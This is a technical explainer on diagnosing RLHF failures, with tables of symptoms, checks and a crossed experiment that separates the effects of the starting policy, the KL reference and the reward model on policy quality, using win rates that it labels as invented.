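| Reward never rises | It almost never writes a good response | A reward model that can't tell good responses from bad, a poor learning rate, a bug | Sample 16 responses per prompt before training, have an independent judge look for good ones, and see whether the reward model scores them higher |
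| Reward rises while human ratings fall | Its responses gave the reward model little evidence about what the policy now writes | Careless labels, too small a β, too long a run | Have people compare the policy's responses with the checkpoint's, and check the results against the reward model's predictions |
| The fault is already present after SFT | The demonstrations taught it | The pretrained model already had it, or the prompt format produces it | Measure how often it occurs in the pretrained, supervised and final models on the same prompts |
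| Variety falls early | SFT had already concentrated probability on a few responses | A reward model that favours one style, a low sampling temperature, too high a learning rate | Count distinct answers before the first update and again after a few batches |
| KL grows without improvement | As an overconfident reference, it gives harmless rewording a very low probability | Longer responses, mismatched sampling settings, a reward for irrelevant style | Check that the KL starts at zero, divide it by response length, and inspect the tokens that contribute most |

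If the reward never rises and none of the sampled responses is good, the starting policy is the likely cause. If some responses are good but score no higher than the rest, the reward model is the likely cause. If the good responses do score higher, the most likely causes are the learning rate and the code. The KL penalty is an unlikely cause when the same checkpoint is both the starting policy and the KL reference, because the penalty then starts at zero.

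Similar rewards can also mean that the policy is already good. Malik and colleagues considered using several stronger models to generate responses for their best-of-16 test, but too many of the responses were correct for the test to distinguish well between reward models. They used the weaker Tulu 3 SFT model instead.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes a run in which the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the policy to be better. The KL and response length had also risen, and perplexity (which is lower when the policy assigns higher probability to its own text) had fallen. These changes are useful warning signs, but they don't identify the cause.

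A reward model can contribute to this problem even if its accuracy looks normal. The same team found that a reward model trained for only 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full epoch, but gave unsatisfactory results in PPO.

Suppose a fault appears in 5% of the pretrained model's answers, 40% of the supervised model's and 38% of the final model's. SFT introduced most of it, and reinforcement learning failed to remove it. To see why, a developer can edit the fault out of 100 responses and score both versions with the reward model. If the scores barely change, the reward model gave little signal for removing the fault. If the corrected versions score much higher, the developer can then check how often the supervised model produces a response without the fault.

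Growth in the KL from the supervised model is not evidence of progress, and responses can improve with little of it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports a run in which responses became significantly better while this KL stayed almost at zero.

### A crossed experiment

If these tests don't settle the question, a developer can vary the three roles separately, using a weak checkpoint (W) and a strong one (S). To trace a particular fault, the two should differ only in the suspected cause. For example, the developer could train both the same way but remove the suspect demonstrations from the data for S.

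The developer then trains a reward model for each checkpoint, initialised from that checkpoint's weights and using its responses for the comparisons. The prompts, labellers and number of comparisons should be the same for both. Both reward models stay frozen during reinforcement learning, because collecting new comparisons from each policy would make them differ in other ways too.

There are eight ways to assign the two checkpoints to the three roles. The invented win rates below are how often people prefer each final policy's response to one from a baseline model. The baseline must be the same for all eight runs, because if each policy were compared with its own starting point, the runs with a weak start would have a weaker baseline.

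| Run | Initialisation | Reference | Source of the reward model | Invented win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | Weak | Weak | Weak | 40 |
| SWW | Strong | Weak | Weak | 46 |
| WSW | Weak | Strong | Weak | 45 |
| SSW | Strong | Strong | Weak | 52 |
| WWS | Weak | Weak | Strong | 50 |
| SWS | Strong | Weak | Strong | 57 |
| WSS | Weak | Strong | Strong | 55 |
| SSS | Strong | Strong | Strong | 64 |

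Four pairs of runs differ only in their initialisation. The strong initialisation adds 6 points (46 − 40), 7 (52 − 45), 7 (57 − 50) and 9 (64 − 55), an average of 7.25. The same calculation gives 5.75 for the reference (differences of 5, 6, 5 and 7) and 10.75 for the reward model (10, 11, 10 and 12).

With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, one run's win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 points. Each effect is the difference between two averages of four runs, so its standard error is 2.2 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 1.6 points. All three effects are more than three times that size.

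The effects are harder to rank because the difference between any two has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The reward model's effect is 3.5 points larger than the initialisation's, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Variation between training runs

These standard errors cover only variation from the choice of prompts and the judgements on them. Two runs with the same settings can also end differently because of random choices during training, which developers control with a number called the seed. If this variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of each effect rises from 1.6 to 2.6 points, and adding prompts cannot reduce it below 2.1. Running each combination with three seeds, for 24 runs in total, would reduce it to about 1.5.

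Published results suggest 3 points is plausible when the reward is easy to exploit. In grade-school mathematics runs by Ackermann and colleagues, the standard deviation of the smaller model's accuracy across three seeds was 0.3 to 1.2 points when a program checked the answers and 1.7 to 3.8 when a language model judged them.

Malik and colleagues report results for two pairs of reward models with identical listed settings, and the policies trained with them differed by 0.8 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other. The nine best policies were about as close together, so their order probably means little. These nine have a larger and more convincing lead over the policies trained with Llama-based reward models.

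Repeating only the reinforcement learning is enough to compare two particular checkpoints. Testing an SFT recipe also requires repeating the supervised training, because two checkpoints from the same recipe may differ. For one model size, Ackermann and colleagues ran their whole pipeline three times from SFT onwards.

### When the roles interact

A component's average effect can be misleading if it works well only with certain others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this can happen with reward models and starting policies. Learning slows when rewards hardly vary, and a reward model's scores may vary for one policy but not for another. The proof constructs two groups of starting policies with the same average true reward, and two reward models, each better for training a different group. It covers a simplified type of policy, so it shows that such cases exist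 but not how common they are.

Suppose the win rate is 55% when the initialisation and the reward model come from the same checkpoint, and 45% when they come from different ones. The average effect of each would be zero, even though changing either one alone would move the win rate by 10 points. So the developer should look at the four separate differences as well as the two averages.

In the eight invented runs, the strong initialisation adds 6.5 points on average with the weak reference and 8 with the strong one. But the standard error of that 1.5-point difference is about 3.2, so the experiment would detect only large interactions.

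### Differences in KL and β

In four of the eight runs, the initialisation and the reference are different models, so the KL penalty acts from the first update. An adaptive controller would make this worse: if the two models start 12 nats apart and the target is 8, it raises β before the policy has moved. A fixed β avoids this increase. Recording the policy's KL from both its starting point and the reference also helps.

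The best β can vary greatly with the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) showed this for DPO in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter supervised models on the same 64,000 comparisons, using either the model itself or a stronger model as the reference. They scored the results by length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

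| Starting model (score before DPO) | Reference | Score at β = 0.01 | Best score | Best β tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT (7.57) | Itself | 16.25 | 16.25 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B SFT (7.57) | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 17.18 | 20.25 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B SFT (7.57) | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 15.37 | 0.01 |
| Tulu 2 7B (8.50) | Itself | 7.86 | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Tulu 2 7B (8.50) | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Broken output | 7.85 | 1.0 |
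| Tulu 2 7B (8.50) | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 9.16 | 11.17 | 1.0 |

For the Mistral model, the stronger Mistral reference improved the score by 0.9 points with β fixed at 0.01, and by 4.0 points with β tuned for each reference. An experimenter who used a single β would have missed most of the benefit.

A stronger reference didn't always help. Llama 3 70B was the strongest model in the experiment, but Mistral did slightly worse with it as the reference than with Mistral itself. The team suggested that the reference needs to resemble the model being trained, for instance by sharing a base model. The results fit this explanation, but they include only four pairings with a stronger reference, and Tulu's 0.7-point gain from Llama 3 is small enough to be due to chance.

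In the crossed experiment, the developer should tune β separately for each pairing of reference and reward model, because the best β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Each pairing should get the same number of tuning trials, on prompts outside the final 500. Results at one shared β are also worth reporting. If the weak reference is worse only at the shared value, lowering β may be enough to fix the problem.

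Models that split text into tokens differently cannot always be combined. PPO's penalty compares the policy and the reference token by token, so the two need the same tokenizer. DPO needs only the probability of each whole response, so Tulu 2 could use Llama 3 as its reference. Malik and colleagues also used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers was complicated to implement.

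### Judging the final policies

The reward model used in training can't judge the final comparison. If the strong reward model scored all eight policies, the four trained with it would have an advantage that might not reflect better responses. People should judge the responses without knowing which run produced them. If that is too expensive, a separate model can judge most of them, with people checking a sample. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, GPT-4's verdicts were close to those of human judges, although it gave more ties on replies to harmful prompts.

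The developer should also report results separately for different kinds of prompt, because an overall score could hide a decline on some of them. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without a KL penalty, using a program to check the answers. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the categories that were originally easiest for the model, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

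### A three-run version

With a small budget, the most useful runs are WWW, SSS and WWS. Each run uses the same model as its initialisation and its reference, so the KL starts at zero.

The developer probably already has WWW, since that pipeline produced the fault, so the next run is SSS. If SSS is no better than WWW, the supervised stage is probably not the cause and the third run is unnecessary. In the invented example, SSS is 24 points better.

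The WWS run then splits the improvement into 10 points from the strong reward model (50 − 40) and 14 from the strong initialisation and reference together (64 − 50). If separating those two matters, adding SWS as a fourth run would attribute 7 points to each.

Each of these differences comes from a single pair of runs, so its standard error is about 3.2 points, not counting variation between seeds. How the points are divided among the roles also depends on the order of the changes. If the third run were SSW instead of WWS, the reward model would account for 12 points and the other two roles for 12. This version of the test can therefore detect a large cause but not measure its effect precisely.

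### Published experiments that separate the roles

Few published experiments change one role and hold the others fixed, and none appears to cross all three with a learned reward model.

The evidence is best for the reward model, because the 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues all had the same starting policy. Evidence on the reference comes from the DPO experiments above, the comparison of fixed and reset references by Ackermann and colleagues, and InstructGPT's runs with GPT-3 as the reference. The clearest tests of initialisation had no KL term and used verifiable rewards, so they don't show how much the starting policy matters in ordinary RLHF.

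Other studies that seem to test the starting policy also change the reference. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares ways to start each new round of training, including returning to the supervised model and averaging the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies. The averaged model becomes both the new starting policy and the new KL reference. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT to make the sizes easier to compare, and *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also held the reward model fixed while varying the policy's size, but in both studies the starting policy and the reference still changed together.

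*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also leaves unclear whether initialisation caused the failure of its run without SFT. In that run, the policy started from the pretrained model and lost much of its ability to write coherent text. The paper doesn't state whether the KL reference was still the supervised model. If it was, the run tested the initialisation alone. If the pretrained model was also the reference, either the initialisation or the reference could explain the failure.

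*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) describes separate mechanisms for the checkpoint's two roles, as starting policy and as KL reference. It studies distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to lose rare behaviours. The paper uses "sampling trap" for cases where the policy rarely produces the lost behaviour, and "learning trap" for cases where the KL penalty discourages it.

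The first experiment used simple probability distributions in two dimensions, with 20 seeds, and the second used small language models, with three. The reward was a known function, so errors in a learned reward model could not have affected the results. Applying PPO to the larger model and then distilling it gave higher rewards than distilling first, and training the distilled model for longer did not close the gap in the simple experiment. But the larger model replaced the smaller one as both starting policy and reference, so the results can't show how much each trap contributed. Training the distilled model with the larger one as its reference would separate the two effects. If the lost behaviour still didn't return, the sampling trap would be the likelier explanation.
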